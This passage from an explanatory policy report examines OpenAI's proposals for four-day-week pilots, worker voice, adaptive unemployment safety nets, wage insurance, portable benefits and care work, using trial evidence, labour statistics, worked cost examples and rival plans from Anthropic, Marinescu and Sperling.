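The most widely reported version is a pilot of a 32-hour or four-day week with no loss of pay. In the passage NDTV quotes, OpenAI suggests giving employers and unions an incentive to run time-limited pilots that "hold output and service levels constant". The employers and unions would then convert the saved hours into a permanently shorter week, paid time off that workers can save up, or both. OpenAI did not say what the incentive would be or who would pay for it.

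The time-off option would work even if AI saves much less than a day a week. Someone who saves an hour a day cannot take every Friday off, but over 48 working weeks the saved hours add up to 30 extra eight-hour days off.

OpenAI also wanted lower operating costs to bring a "durable improvement in workers' benefits", as quoted in Research Live's *OpenAI encourages employers to convert AI efficiency gains into employee benefits*. Companies could put more into pensions, health care and child care, or pay "benefits bonuses" linked to productivity. Workers who lose their jobs to AI would get none of these benefits. Those who keep their jobs would depend more on one employer for health care and retirement, a dependence that another of OpenAI's proposals would reduce. A company could also pay for larger pension contributions by giving smaller raises, much as employers recover their half of the payroll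 tax through lower wages.

OpenAI proposed giving employees a formal role in deciding how their employer introduces AI. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI reasons that employees know best how their work gets done and can help choose where to use AI first, for example on dangerous, repetitive or physically demanding tasks. OpenAI also wrote that AI should not add to workloads, limit autonomy or undercut fair pay.

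A formal role for workers could mean anything from a yearly consultation to a veto, and OpenAI did not specify which. Unions could negotiate such a role, but only about 6 percent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to one. In workplaces without a union, the law forbids employers to control or fund an organization that deals with them over working conditions, so a company that set up its own staff committee to negotiate about AI could be breaking the law.

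OpenAI acknowledged that workers might find AI makes them more productive "without believing they're seeing the benefits", but it proposed nothing that would require employers to share those benefits.

### How much more productive workers would have to be

A worker who earns $1,000 for a 40-hour week costs $25 an hour in wages. If the same $1,000 covers only 32 hours, the cost is $31.25 an hour, or 25 percent more. Output per hour therefore has to rise by 25 percent to keep the labor cost per unit unchanged, which means saving 96 minutes on every eight hours of work.

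Some offices may be able to do that without new technology. *The Four-Day Workweek*, an article in New Labor Forum, describes an eight-week experiment in 2018 at Perpetual Guardian, a New Zealand finance company. Its founder, Andrew Barnes, had read that office workers do only a few hours of real work a day. He offered staff a 32-hour week at full pay if they completed as much work as before, and they did.

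OpenAI's own evidence suggests that AI alone saves less than the 96 minutes a day needed. The company surveyed 9,000 workers at 100 companies and found average savings of 40 to 60 minutes a day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Finds AI Saves Workers Nearly an Hour a Day on Average* (2025). Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's Danish study found that chatbot users saved much less, about 3 percent of their working hours. The table shows what each figure would mean for someone who now works 40 hours a week.

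| Time saved | Minutes in an eight-hour day | Rise in output per hour | Week that keeps output constant | Output in a 32-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish users | 14 | 3% | 38.8 hours | 82% of before |
| OpenAI survey, low end | 40 | 9% | 36.7 hours | 87% |
| OpenAI survey, high end | 60 | 14% | 35 hours | 91% |
| Needed for 32 hours | 96 | 25% | 32 hours | 100% |

Both surveys rely on workers' own estimates, and OpenAI has an interest in a high number. But both predate the models on sale in late 2026, which probably save more time, especially in software. The time saved also varies widely between jobs. Data scientists, engineers, communications staff and accountants were among those who reported the largest savings to OpenAI.

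Even at the high end of OpenAI's range, a company that moved to 32 hours would need about 9 percent more staff to maintain its output. That comes to roughly $10,000 a year per employee for workers like the one in the tax example, who earns $100,000 and costs the company $107,650. An incentive that covered the whole gap would have to be about four times the $2,500 training credit in the Gottheimer and Lawler bill. Companies could narrow the gap by cutting meetings and other wasted time.

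The sociologist Juliet Schor, a leading researcher on the four-day week and an advocate of it, is more optimistic about the next decade. She estimated in 2026 that productivity gains from AI could let 35 million American workers, 28 percent of the workforce, move to 32 hours within ten years, according to *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers* (Sataua, 2026). Most people would still work longer weeks. For any given job, doing 40 hours of work in 32 requires a 25 percent gain in hourly productivity, or about 2.3 percent a year for ten years. All of that gain would have to go into shorter hours, so workers' weekly pay would only keep up with inflation.

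### Trials of shorter hours

The largest four-day week trials began before most workplaces used generative AI, so they test whether people can do the same work in less time, not whether AI helps them do it. The usual model is "100–80–100", which *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week* defines as 100 percent of the pay for 80 percent of the hours, with 100 percent of the previous output. Working four ten-hour days does not qualify because it does not reduce total hours.

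| Trial | Participants | Change in hours | Comparison group | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland, 2015–2020 | About 2,500 public employees | From 40 to 35 or 36 a week | 354 employees | Services held steady or improved in most workplaces |
| United Kingdom, 2022 | 61 organizations, about 2,900 employees | Four-day week or equivalent, for six months | None | 56 organizations continued, 18 of them permanently |
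| Portugal, 2023 | 41 organizations, 332 employees surveyed | From 41 to 36.5 a week on average | 122 employees at 14 companies | Better self-rated health, sleep and satisfaction with free time |
| Six countries, published 2025 | 141 organizations, 2,896 employees | Four-day week, for six months | 12 companies | Less burnout, higher job satisfaction |

*Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours* (Utzet, Soler and colleagues, 2026), a review of 15 studies, describes the Icelandic and Portuguese trials. The Icelandic trials cut the working week from 40 hours to 35 or 36, though newspapers often describe them as a four-day week. To maintain output after a cut of that size, output per hour must rise by 11 to 14 percent, about half of what OpenAI's pilots would need. The Portuguese cut was about as small on average. Iceland's participants included hospital, school and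 social service workers as well as office staff, which makes its results more useful than those of a trial confined to technology firms.

The British result is the most informative about output, even though the trial had no comparison group. A manager who keeps paying full wages for a shorter week is risking the company's money, which is stronger evidence than a favorable survey answer. However, most of the 56 organizations had only extended the policy, and all had volunteered for the trial.

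Fan, Schor and colleagues published the six-country study, *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers’ Well-Being*, in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2025. They explain that the organizations first reorganized their work to make it more efficient, then shortened the week for six months. Average burnout fell from 2.83 to 2.38 on a scale of 1 to 5, and job satisfaction rose from 7.07 to 7.59 on a scale of 0 to 10, The Jerusalem Post reported. Staff at the 12 comparison companies did not show the same improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Largest Trial Yet Finds Four-Day Workweek Boosts Worker Well-Being*. Stress also fell, despite worries that squeezing five days of work into four would increase it, as Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* notes.

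These are moderate improvements in well-being, and some may come from the reorganization. If a company abolishes pointless meetings and gives everyone Friday off, a survey cannot show which change made people happier. The study also does not establish that output held up. The main source on output is Schor's wider research on 245 organizations, which reported steady or better productivity and little increase in the intensity of work, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Surprising Viability of the Four-Day Workweek*.

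The evidence from the trials was less clear-cut than the headlines suggested. Companies volunteered to take part, and those that expected a shorter week to fail were unlikely to do so. 4 Day Week Global, which campaigns for the policy, invited the researchers to study its trials. The British and six-country samples also probably overlap, so they should not count as independent confirmations. Participants knew what the trial was for, and most presumably wanted to keep their day off, which gave them a reason to work unusually hard for six months and to report that the trial was going well. The journal rejected Fan's paper in March 2024, after four reviewers had assessed it, and reconsidered only when the researchers appealed, though the appeal does not make the results wrong.

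Random assignment would deal with much of this. A bank with 40 similar branches could draw lots to choose 20 for a 32-hour week, agree in advance how to measure output and service, and compare the two groups for a year or more. Only two of the 15 studies that Utzet and colleagues reviewed were randomized, and five of the seven Swedish studies analyzed the same group of workers. Every study that measured work–life balance found an improvement, as did 82 percent of those that measured mental health and 58 percent of those that measured general health. The reviewers warn that researchers may be more likely to publish favorable results. They also note that women often spent the extra time on housework and caring for relatives.

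Results from a compulsory change are less encouraging. When France cut the standard week from 39 to 35 hours, more than 11,000 employees at the national electricity and gas companies moved to the new schedule, whether or not their managers supported it. The study in the review found no significant improvement in their health overall, and blue-collar workers rated their own health lower afterward. The study did not measure output, but it gives reason to doubt that results from volunteers would apply to everyone.

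In care work, shorter hours can require more staff. A nursing home that must have a nurse on duty for all 168 hours of the week needs 4.2 full-time nurses if each works 40 hours, and 5.25 if each works 32. AI might shorten their paperwork, but it would not reduce the number of hours a nurse must be on duty. In a Swedish nursing home that cut shifts from eight hours to six, 72 percent of nurses reported good health, compared with 60 percent at a home that kept the longer shifts. Keeping the same number of nurses on duty with six-hour shifts takes a third more staff. The benefit may be worth the money, but the shorter day does not save enough to cover the extra wages.

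### What AI has done to workloads so far

Without a commitment to shorter hours, AI seems to have made some people busier. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a 200-person American technology company for eight months. They reported in *Harvard Business Review* in 2026 that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. Ye regularly observed people at work, attended meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews.

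Ye told Counts, a writer at Berkeley's business school, how this happened. People took on work that a colleague used to do or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, because AI made tasks so easy to start. They ran AI processes in the background while reviewing code or sitting in meetings, and some supervised several agents at once. In the moment they described momentum and new abilities, but when they looked back on their work as a whole, some felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off.

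Ye warned that this could become a cycle in which people produce more, their extra effort becomes the normal standard, and the higher standard pushes them to take on still more. Constant switching and too little rest can lead to errors, so a company may mistake overwork for higher productivity.

This evidence is detailed, but the research was still in progress, covered one company whose staff had broad access to AI, and had no comparison group. It does show a gap in OpenAI's proposal for worker voice. A formal right to object to heavier workloads helps when a manager imposes them, but many of these employees had increased their own. Ye recommends habits such as protecting time for concentration, handling non-urgent AI output in batches, and pausing before major decisions.

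*AI and the Extended Workday* (2025), by Wei Jiang and colleagues, found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. In American time diaries from 2004 to 2023, people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure. The link was stronger in competitive markets, where workers have less power to keep the gains from AI. But exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, not whether a given person used it, and the diaries end only about a year after ChatGPT's release.

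Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant change in working hours, and the time people saved with AI did little to raise their pay. Their records are strong evidence against claims that AI has already transformed working time, because they cover thousands of workplaces and do not rely on people's memory.

The Danish and Californian findings conflict less than they seem to. Official records count the hours an employer reports, so they can miss prompts sent from home in the evening, and they don't measure how hard people work during the hours counted. Danish workers used earlier chatbots and mostly saved a little time, while the Californian employees had better tools and worked in a company eager to use them. OpenAI's respondents could have saved the hour a day they reported on particular tasks and still gone home at the usual time if they spent that hour on other work.

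The AI agents of late 2026 can carry out much longer tasks with little supervision. They could intensify work further by giving each person more agents to direct, or reduce it by leaving less for people to do, but neither change would automatically give workers an extra day off.

### Why saved time may not become free time

Suppose a company has 100 employees like the one in the tax example, and AI makes each of them 25 percent more productive. The company can give them all a four-day week and keep its output and labor cost the same as before. If it instead keeps only 80 of them, on five days, it can produce just as much and save about $2.15 million a year, before paying for the AI.

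A company with a four-day week also has to compete with companies that cut staff instead. If wages make up 60 percent of costs, a rival that cuts its staff by a fifth can lower its total costs by 12 percent, again before paying for AI, and then lower its prices. The company with the four-day week could lose customers until it gives up the policy. Rested employees are less likely to quit and cost less in health care, as Schor told Boston College, but those savings would have to be very large to match a 12 percent price cut.

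Some employers may still choose shorter hours, especially if staff are scarce. Axios' *The four-day workweek gets a new booster* (2025) reported that the head of a software startup had moved the company to a 32-hour week at full pay because of AI. That was easier for an employer whose workers could easily find other jobs. If AI makes jobs scarcer, employees will have less power to demand shorter hours just as employers become more able to afford them.

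Altman does not expect AI to bring much leisure either. TechRadar's *Feeling stressed and overworked* quotes him saying on the podcast *Relentless* that, despite long-standing promises that technology would reduce work, "somehow we never get the promise of the four-hour workweek". He attributed this largely to people's enjoyment of work and competition. A four-hour week is far more extreme than a four-day one, so his view doesn't contradict the paper. But if saved time tends to go into more work, voluntary pilots are a weak way to change that.

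History offers some evidence that both technology and politics shorten working hours. Americans worked more than 70 hours a week in the early 19th century, and the economic historian Robert Whaples has traced a gradual decline from then to the 40-hour law, according to Wake Forest University's *3 ways AI can smooth our inevitable move to a four-day workweek* (2024). Rising productivity made the decline affordable. Unions campaigned for shorter hours for decades, and Ford adopted a five-day, 40-hour week for its factory workers in 1926, before the law required it. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set a 44-hour standard and lowered it to 40 hours by 1940.

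The standard has not changed since, although output per hour has grown enormously. Jacobin's *It's Well Past Time for a Four-Day Workweek* (2026) argues that the eight-hour day came from labor struggle, not enlightened employers, and that any further cut will come the same way. Schor similarly says the United States stopped leading on shorter hours in the 1980s and 1990s, when unions were losing power. In These Times' *A 4-Day Work Week Sounds Great. How Do We Get One?* reports that by the time Schor published *The Overworked American* some 35 years ago, Americans were working about 164 more hours a year than in the early 1970s. Iceland also fits this account, since unions there followed the trials by negotiating agreements that gave most of the country's workers shorter hours or the right to them.

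But weak unions probably explain only part of this. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, estimates that typical hourly pay has risen about 33 percent since 1979, while net productivity has risen about 90 percent. At the higher pay, a typical worker could now earn a 1979 week's pay in about 30 hours. Many people would rather have the extra money than the extra day, and others never had the choice because few employers let full-time staff work four-fifths of the hours for four-fifths of the pay.

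### Bills and pilots since April 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, want to change the law instead of relying on employers. On September 8 they announced they were reintroducing the Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act, which Takano first proposed in 2021. Sanders introduced a Senate version in March 2024, which was referred to committee but never became law (U.S. Congress, *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act*, 2024).

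The bill would lower the weekly overtime threshold from 40 hours to 32 over the four years after it became law, Sataua reports. Longer weeks would remain legal. Employers could not cut weekly pay or benefits because of the change, and they would also owe overtime after eight hours in a day and double pay after 12.

Under the bill, a worker who now earns $1,000 for 40 hours would earn the same amount for 32, or $31.25 an hour. An employer who still wanted 40 hours would pay time and a half for the last eight, or $375, raising the weekly wage to $1,375. Hiring someone else for those eight hours at the normal rate would cost $250. The bill therefore encourages employers to spread the work among more people, but either choice costs more than today unless productivity rises.

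The bill's coverage is a poor match for the benefits of AI. It applies to "nonexempt" employees, whom federal law entitles to overtime pay, according to the Office of Representative Mark Takano's *Rep. Takano, Sen. Sanders Reintroduce 32 Hour Workweek Act* (2026). Many salaried professionals are exempt, including a large share of the engineers and data scientists who reported the biggest time savings to OpenAI. The bill would cover many shop assistants, drivers and care workers, whose employers could not easily fit 40 hours of work into 32.

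Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, opposed the 2024 version, arguing that businesses need a 40-hour week to stay competitive at home and abroad and that a federal mandate would be catastrophic, according to Medill on the Hill's *Sanders presses for 32 hour workweek in new bill and hearing* (2024). A national rule would remove part of the problem, since American competitors would face the same cost. Foreign competitors would not, so the objection is strongest for manufacturers and other exporters and weakest for restaurants and hospitals.

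Sanders presented the bill as a way to give working families a share of the gains from AI. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, endorsed it, as did the unions for auto workers, nurses and service employees, according to his office's *Sanders, Takano Reintroduce Bill to Move Toward 32-Hour Workweek*. Congress had not passed it by early December, so it faces the same January deadline as the AI tax bills.

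OpenAI has not announced a 32-hour pilot for its own staff, although it could start one without waiting for a government. Neither the April announcement nor the June update on its website mentions one. A pilot would be a useful test because the company has early access to its own models and many employees in jobs where AI saves the most time.

For now, unions are pursuing the idea contract by contract. Labor Notes' *Labor’s Answer to A.I* urges them to bargain for a 32-hour week in response to AI, and reports that some have won smaller concessions, such as a 36-hour week or a paid day off every other week. To match the output of a 40-hour week, a 36-hour week needs about 11 percent more output per hour, within the range of savings OpenAI's survey found.

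## Unemployment support, portable benefits and care work

OpenAI proposed an adaptive safety net for people who lose their jobs to AI. The company first wants existing programs, such as unemployment insurance and food assistance, to work properly for everyone who needs them. The government would then define extra support in advance: more flexible unemployment benefits, fast cash payments, training vouchers and wage insurance, which replaces part of the pay someone loses by taking a lower-paid job.

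The extra support would start when measures of AI-related job losses crossed set thresholds, without a new law each time, and wind down as the job market recovered, Quartz reported. This would avoid delays in Congress, which can last months while people run out of money. But the proposal depends heavily on which measures and thresholds are used, and OpenAI did not name either.

### How triggers work

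The economist Claudia Sahm designed the best-known trigger in 2019 to start payments to households early in a recession. Under the Sahm rule, payments begin when the average national unemployment rate over the latest three months is at least half a percentage point above the lowest three-month average of the previous year. The rule had an excellent record of spotting recessions until July 2024, when unemployment rose enough to meet it, partly because more people had started looking for work, but no recession followed.

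The United States already has an automatic trigger for extending unemployment insurance. Most states pay regular benefits for up to 26 weeks, and the Extended Benefits program, which dates from 1970, adds up to 13 more when unemployment in a state is high. Under the basic test, the share of insured workers receiving regular benefits must average at least 5 percent over 13 weeks and be at least 20 percent higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. States can also choose an alternative test, which requires the total unemployment rate to be at least 6.5 percent and at least 10 percent higher than in either of the previous two years.

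The basic test works badly in states with stingy benefits. Florida pays at most $275 a week for at most 12 weeks, according to The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn’t Ready for Artificial Intelligence*. Someone still jobless in the 13th week loses regular benefits and drops out of the count, which makes the threshold harder to reach. The extension lasts at most half as long as regular benefits, so a Floridian would get no more than six extra weeks.

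Anthropic (2026) published its own economic policy framework in June and criticized these triggers for starting "late and unevenly". It wants extensions to be automatic and uniform across states. Anthropic would use the unemployment rate as its main guide, with a baseline of about 5 percent and much larger temporary support at about 10 percent. The rate was 4.4 percent in February 2026, and roughly 9.5 million more people would have to be unemployed for it to reach 10 percent.

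### Job losses that a national trigger would miss

Suppose AI eliminates a fifth of the country's 2.8 million customer service jobs, or 560,000, in one year. If all of those workers were unemployed at the same time, the national unemployment rate would rise by about 0.33 percentage points, given a labor force of around 170 million. The actual rise would be smaller because some would find other work and others would stop looking. The Sahm rule would not start any payments, even though the occupation had lost a fifth of its jobs.

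A statewide average can obscure a regional shock in the same way. If a city with 200,000 workers loses 10,000 call center and office jobs, its unemployment rate could jump from 4 to 9 percent. If the state has 5 million workers and also started at 4 percent, its rate would rise only to 4.2 percent, far below the Extended Benefits threshold.

Tests for rising unemployment can miss a gradual increase. Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers sudden mass redundancies from AI unlikely. If unemployment rose by a steady 0.4 points a year, it would go from 4.4 to 6.4 percent in five years without ever meeting the Sahm rule, which looks back only 12 months. The tests for Extended Benefits have a similar weakness because they compare a state's unemployment rate with its rate in the previous two years. If the rate climbed to 8 percent and stayed there, the extra weeks of benefits would soon stop even though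 unemployment had not fallen.

Unemployment can also fall because people give up looking for work, and a trigger could then end their support. Anthropic would therefore also track labor force participation, underemployment, wages and the labor share. Paying out whenever the share of working-age people with jobs fell below a fixed level would address several of these problems. That measure includes people who have given up looking, and the support would not expire after two bad years, though it would still miss the customer service workers.

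### Measuring AI's effects and setting the threshold

A trigger for a single occupation needs much finer data. The government's monthly household survey reaches only several hundred customer service workers, so their measured unemployment rate can move by a percentage point or more by chance. Payroll records are far more detailed and have already shown a fall in jobs for young workers in occupations exposed to AI. Unemployment claims arrive weekly, and states could record each claimant's occupation. But a company that uses AI to avoid hiring lays nobody off, so there are no claims to count. Recent graduates are especially easy to miss because they have no previous job to record and usually cannot claim benefits. Unemployment among young graduates averaged 5.5 percent over a year, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures that Common Dreams reported, well above the national rate.

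None of these sources shows that AI caused a job loss. Brookings notes that all existing trackers rely on indirect signs, such as layoffs in occupations that AI could affect. A bipartisan Senate bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would require companies to disclose layoffs related to AI. That would help, but companies would have reasons to misreport the cause. "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs made for other reasons, would inflate the count, while an executive who expects a tax on automation may blame weak sales for layoffs that AI caused.

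Hybrid Horizons' *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You* asks who would measure the disruption and decide when support begins. AI companies have some of the best information about how businesses use their products, but they should not control a statistic that could lead to new taxes on them. Government statisticians are a better choice, though they are not immune to pressure. President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025 after a weak jobs report, and the pressure would grow if a tenth of a percentage point decided whether the government spent billions of dollars. Congress could write the formula into law and let an independent panel recommend changes. Changing the formula would take longer than if the labor secretary controlled it, but manipulating it before an election would be much harder.

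It would be easier to support unemployed workers without asking why they lost their jobs. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for workers displaced by foreign trade, required proof that trade was to blame. Gene Sperling, who ran the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, writes in *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* that investigating the cause often delayed help when workers needed it most. He also thinks the rule was unfair, since a worker whose employer went bankrupt needed just as much help.

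OpenAI may repeat this mistake. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* quotes OpenAI's paper as proposing a "package of temporary, expanded safety nets" and referring to "industry-specific displacement". The institute, a Washington think tank, fears that this wording could lead to the same narrow eligibility rules. The government could reasonably use a statistic about AI to decide when to expand support, as long as each applicant only has to show that a job has ended.

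### Unemployment pay and the lesson of 2020

The employee in the tax example earns $100,000 a year, or about $1,920 a week. In Florida, unemployment insurance would replace 14 percent of that weekly wage and pay $3,300 in total. Kentucky and Iowa have also shortened their benefits, and the share of jobless workers who receive anything is close to a record low. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* attributes this partly to eligible people not applying because the rules confuse them or the process wears them down.

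Several writers would start by improving ordinary unemployment insurance, because a trigger cannot fix a program that pays too little to too few people. The program already exists in all 50 states and responds to many kinds of shock, as The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* points out. The difficulty is political. Bipartisan commissions have recommended basic improvements since 1980, according to *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss* from NELP, a workers' rights advocacy group.

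Unemployment benefits depend on state offices that can pay them. In March 2020 Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's unemployment pay, largely because many states' computers could not calculate a percentage of each person's old wage. The flat amount gave most recipients more than they had earned at work. Many states took months to set up the emergency extensions, and the Government Accountability Office later estimated fraud in the pandemic programs at $100 billion to $135 billion. If Congress created an automatic trigger without replacing those systems, people would be paid late even though the support had officially started on time.

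Michael Solon and Gramm argue in *Government Won’t Help the AI Job Transition* that past safety nets failed and that expanding them could leave millions of people idle. The concern is reasonable when employers are hiring, and participants in the OpenResearch cash study did work somewhat less. But Anthropic cites research on the Great Recession and the pandemic that found longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work and helped families keep up essential spending. The objection also weakens as jobs become scarcer, because people have fewer offers to turn down.

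### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays people only if they go back to work, so it is the most direct answer to Solon and Gramm. Trade Adjustment Assistance included a version for workers aged 50 and over. It paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one, up to $10,000 over two years, if the new job paid no more than $50,000 a year.

In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive used the age limit as a natural experiment. Someone who loses a job at 49 is much like someone who loses one at 50, but only the older worker could get the insurance. Workers who qualified were more likely to have a job in the following years and earned more in total, mainly because they went back to work sooner. The program paid for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue.

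Suppose the $100,000 employee takes a job at $45,000 and receives the full $10,000. If unemployment benefits are $500 a week, the government is better off by about $630 for each week sooner the worker returns, including payroll tax on the new wage. The insurance covers its cost if it shortens the search by about 16 weeks. The insurance loses money on anyone who would have taken the same job just as quickly without it.

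For the employee, though, $10,000 replaces only 9 percent of the $110,000 in pay lost over those two years. The program suited factory workers with smaller losses. A version for displaced professionals would need a higher limit, which makes it less likely to pay for itself. Anthropic describes the evidence from Canada and Germany as "less encouraging". The Canadian experiment offered displaced workers 75 percent of their lost earnings for up to two years.

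The American result is strong evidence for a larger trial, especially because the comparison at age 50 is clean. But it provides little evidence about a job market in which AI has removed many of the positions people might move into. In that market, insured workers might only take jobs that others would have filled, which would shrink the government's savings.

### Retraining

Government retraining has a worse record. OpenAI's training vouchers sound similar to those jobseekers could receive for approved courses under the Workforce Investment Act, the main federal program from 1998 to 2014. A large randomized evaluation of that program found that career counseling and job-search help raised earnings modestly, but that adding money for training brought little or no further gain over two and a half years of follow-up.

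Programs that train people for particular employers or industries have done much better. Several randomized studies found that they raised earnings by more than 10 percent. But these programs mostly served low-wage workers and screened applicants for the ability and motivation to finish. A program that moves a cashier into a technical job may not help a software engineer who already earned more than that job pays.

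Sperling blames mutual distrust for part of the problem. Employers doubt that public programs teach useful skills, and workers hesitate to pay for childcare and give up their time when they doubt a job will follow. He would put the money into apprenticeships and partnerships between employers and community colleges, where the job is part of the arrangement. If AI keeps changing which skills employers want, an employer who has promised to hire the trainees also has a reason to keep the course up to date.

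### Benefits that follow the worker

Losing a job in the United States often means losing health insurance too. The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards argued in the Miami Herald that this is the main obstacle to any long-term support for the unemployed. Many employers also take back their retirement contributions if a worker leaves within the first few years. Brookings suggests cutting that period to three or six months, because AI may make people change jobs more often.

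OpenAI would go further and use accounts "attached to the individual, not the job" (quoted in Nicastro, 2026, *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*). Several payers would contribute to each account, which could cover health care, retirement and training. Someone who worked 20 hours a week for a hospital and 15 for a delivery company might receive contributions from both in proportion to hours or pay. The idea appeals across the political spectrum. Nicastro, writing for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, disliked most of OpenAI's plans for redistribution but praised this one because tying insurance to employers makes people afraid to change jobs.

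States have mostly tried voluntary portable benefits for independent contractors. Utah passed the first such law in 2023, and Alabama and Tennessee followed in 2025. These laws let a company contribute to a contractor's benefits without the contribution counting in court as evidence that the contractor is an employee. In a Pennsylvania pilot, the delivery company DoorDash contributed 4 percent of couriers' earnings before tips, or $800 a year for a courier who earned $20,000. That might pay for some time off but not for health insurance, since the average employer plan for one person cost more than $9,000 in 2025.

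New York has an older, compulsory model. Since 1999, a surcharge on rides in hired cars has paid for drivers' injury insurance, whichever company dispatches them. Every customer pays the surcharge, so a company cannot undercut its rivals by refusing to contribute.

Labor advocates worry that portable benefits will make it easier for companies to avoid hiring employees. Contractors generally have no right to a minimum wage, overtime or unemployment insurance, and they pay both halves of the payroll tax. A company that pays a contractor $50,000 saves $3,825 in payroll tax over paying an employee the same amount. If it puts 4 percent, or $2,000, into a benefits account, it still saves $1,825, and the arrangement looks more respectable. California voters approved a similar trade in 2020 with Proposition 22, which gave app-based drivers some health subsidies but kept them as contractors.

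Supporters reply that millions of people already work as contractors without benefits, and waiting for the law to reclassify them doesn't help them now. That is fair, but providing benefits doesn't require the protection from lawsuits that companies have sought. A law could require the same percentage contribution from anyone who pays for work and leave the test for who counts as an employee unchanged. OpenAI's proposal is broad enough to include this version. The choice matters for the rest of the safety net because a contractor whose clients switch to AI usually cannot claim unemployment benefits, and neither a trigger nor a longer extension would change that.

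### Care work and the family benefit

OpenAI expects childcare, elder care, education, health care and community services to offer work to people whose jobs AI takes over. According to The Decoder's summary, AI could reduce paperwork in these fields, but people would still provide the human contact.

There is plenty of care work to do, but there are too few care jobs that people want to keep. Sperling estimates that 8 to 16 million Americans have disabilities such as autism, Down syndrome or cerebral palsy, while only about 1.5 million trained workers support them. About 40 percent of those workers leave within a year, often for routine service jobs that pay better.

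Pay is the main reason. Home health and personal care aides earned a median of about $35,000 in 2024, so the employee earning $100,000 would lose almost two-thirds of their income by becoming an aide. Raising the pay of 1.5 million disability support workers by $10,000 each would cost $15 billion a year, before payroll tax. Most families could not pay more. Medicaid, the public health program for people with low incomes, already funds much of this care, but the July 2025 tax law cut projected federal spending on it by roughly $900 billion over ten years. AI cannot make up the difference, because home care, like nursing, still requires a person to be present.

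Care jobs may also go to people other than those who lost work. Sperling cites research by the economist David Autor and colleagues on American towns that lost factories to Chinese competition. Employment eventually recovered through health, education and other services, but it took a long time, and the jobs went more to new workers than to those the factories had laid off. Sperling rejects the idea that every programmer could or would want to become a carer, though some might, and others could benefit if a spouse found such a job.

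The "family benefit" would support people who care for their own relatives. They could combine it with part-time work, study or starting a business. OpenAI gave no amount. AARP, which represents older Americans, and the National Alliance for Caregiving counted 63 million family caregivers in 2025. Paying each of them $500 a month would cost $378 billion a year, more than giving every American $1,000. Limiting the benefit to the quarter of caregivers with the heaviest duties would reduce the cost to about $95 billion, but officials would then have to check how much care each person provided at home.

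Sperling supports tax relief, or in some cases pay, for serious caregiving, with clear standards and protection against fraud. He finds it odd that looking after a neighbor's disabled child is a job while looking after one's own is not. A family benefit would partly correct this. It would do less for displaced workers, because most of the money would go to people already providing care. It could also lead some carers, most of them women, to leave paid work and later struggle to return. Letting people combine the benefit with a part-time job, as OpenAI suggests, would reduce that risk.

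### Other plans for the same problem

In *Resilient by Design* (2025), the economist Ioana Marinescu distinguishes temporary disruption from a lasting shortage of jobs. Her AI Adjustment Insurance would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. A second program, the Digital Dividend, would pay everyone a small amount of cash, funded by a tax on the digital sector, and could grow if jobs became scarce across the economy.

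| Plan | Who would get help | What would start it | If jobs stayed scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users of existing programs, plus extra help for displaced workers | Measures of AI disruption crossing a limit | Extra support until the measures recover |
| Anthropic | Displaced workers, including those whose benefits have run out, and new workers who cannot find a job | Mainly the unemployment rate | More permanent support |
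| Marinescu | Workers displaced by AI, plus a small payment to everyone | Losing a job to AI; no trigger for the universal payment | A larger universal payment |
| Sperling | Anyone who loses a job, whatever the cause | Losing a job | Millions of publicly funded jobs in care and education |

Marinescu's first program has the same weakness as Trade Adjustment Assistance, because someone must decide whether AI caused each job loss. Her second program, a small payment to everyone, avoids this problem. In a crisis, increasing a payment that already reaches everyone is also much easier than building a new program, as states discovered in 2020.

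Sperling opposes universal payments because they send money to people who don't need it. His example of funding 20 million jobs at $75,000 each would cost $1.5 trillion a year, not far below total payroll tax revenue. Those jobs would at least provide care and teaching that people lack. His plan is better if AI destroys many jobs but people still want human carers and teachers. If AI can do that work too, Marinescu's dividend would be easier to defend.

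Brookings sorts the options into "brakes," which slow automation; "steers," which influence the choices of employers and workers; "buffers," which reduce the harm from lost income; and "shifts," which change the role of work or who owns the wealth. OpenAI's adaptive safety net is a buffer, its wage-linked tax incentives are a steer, and the wealth fund and four-day week are shifts. OpenAI's economic proposals include almost no brakes. Anthropic, by contrast, would support rules to manage the pace of job losses if unemployment reached about 10 percent, provided the rules applied to every company.

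Governments have mostly acted by restricting the use of AI. In 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals, and other states have considered similar laws. New Jersey legislators have introduced bills for a right to retraining, and New York's governor has set up a commission on protecting workers' economic security. By early December Congress had not passed Senator Kelly's bill to raise unemployment benefits. The OpenAI Foundation says it intends to fund support for people in transition, and lists easier access to unemployment insurance and expanded wage insurance among the needs. A foundation could pay for trials of both, but only legislators can change the benefits a laid-off worker is entitled to.

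## Access to AI, small businesses and electricity

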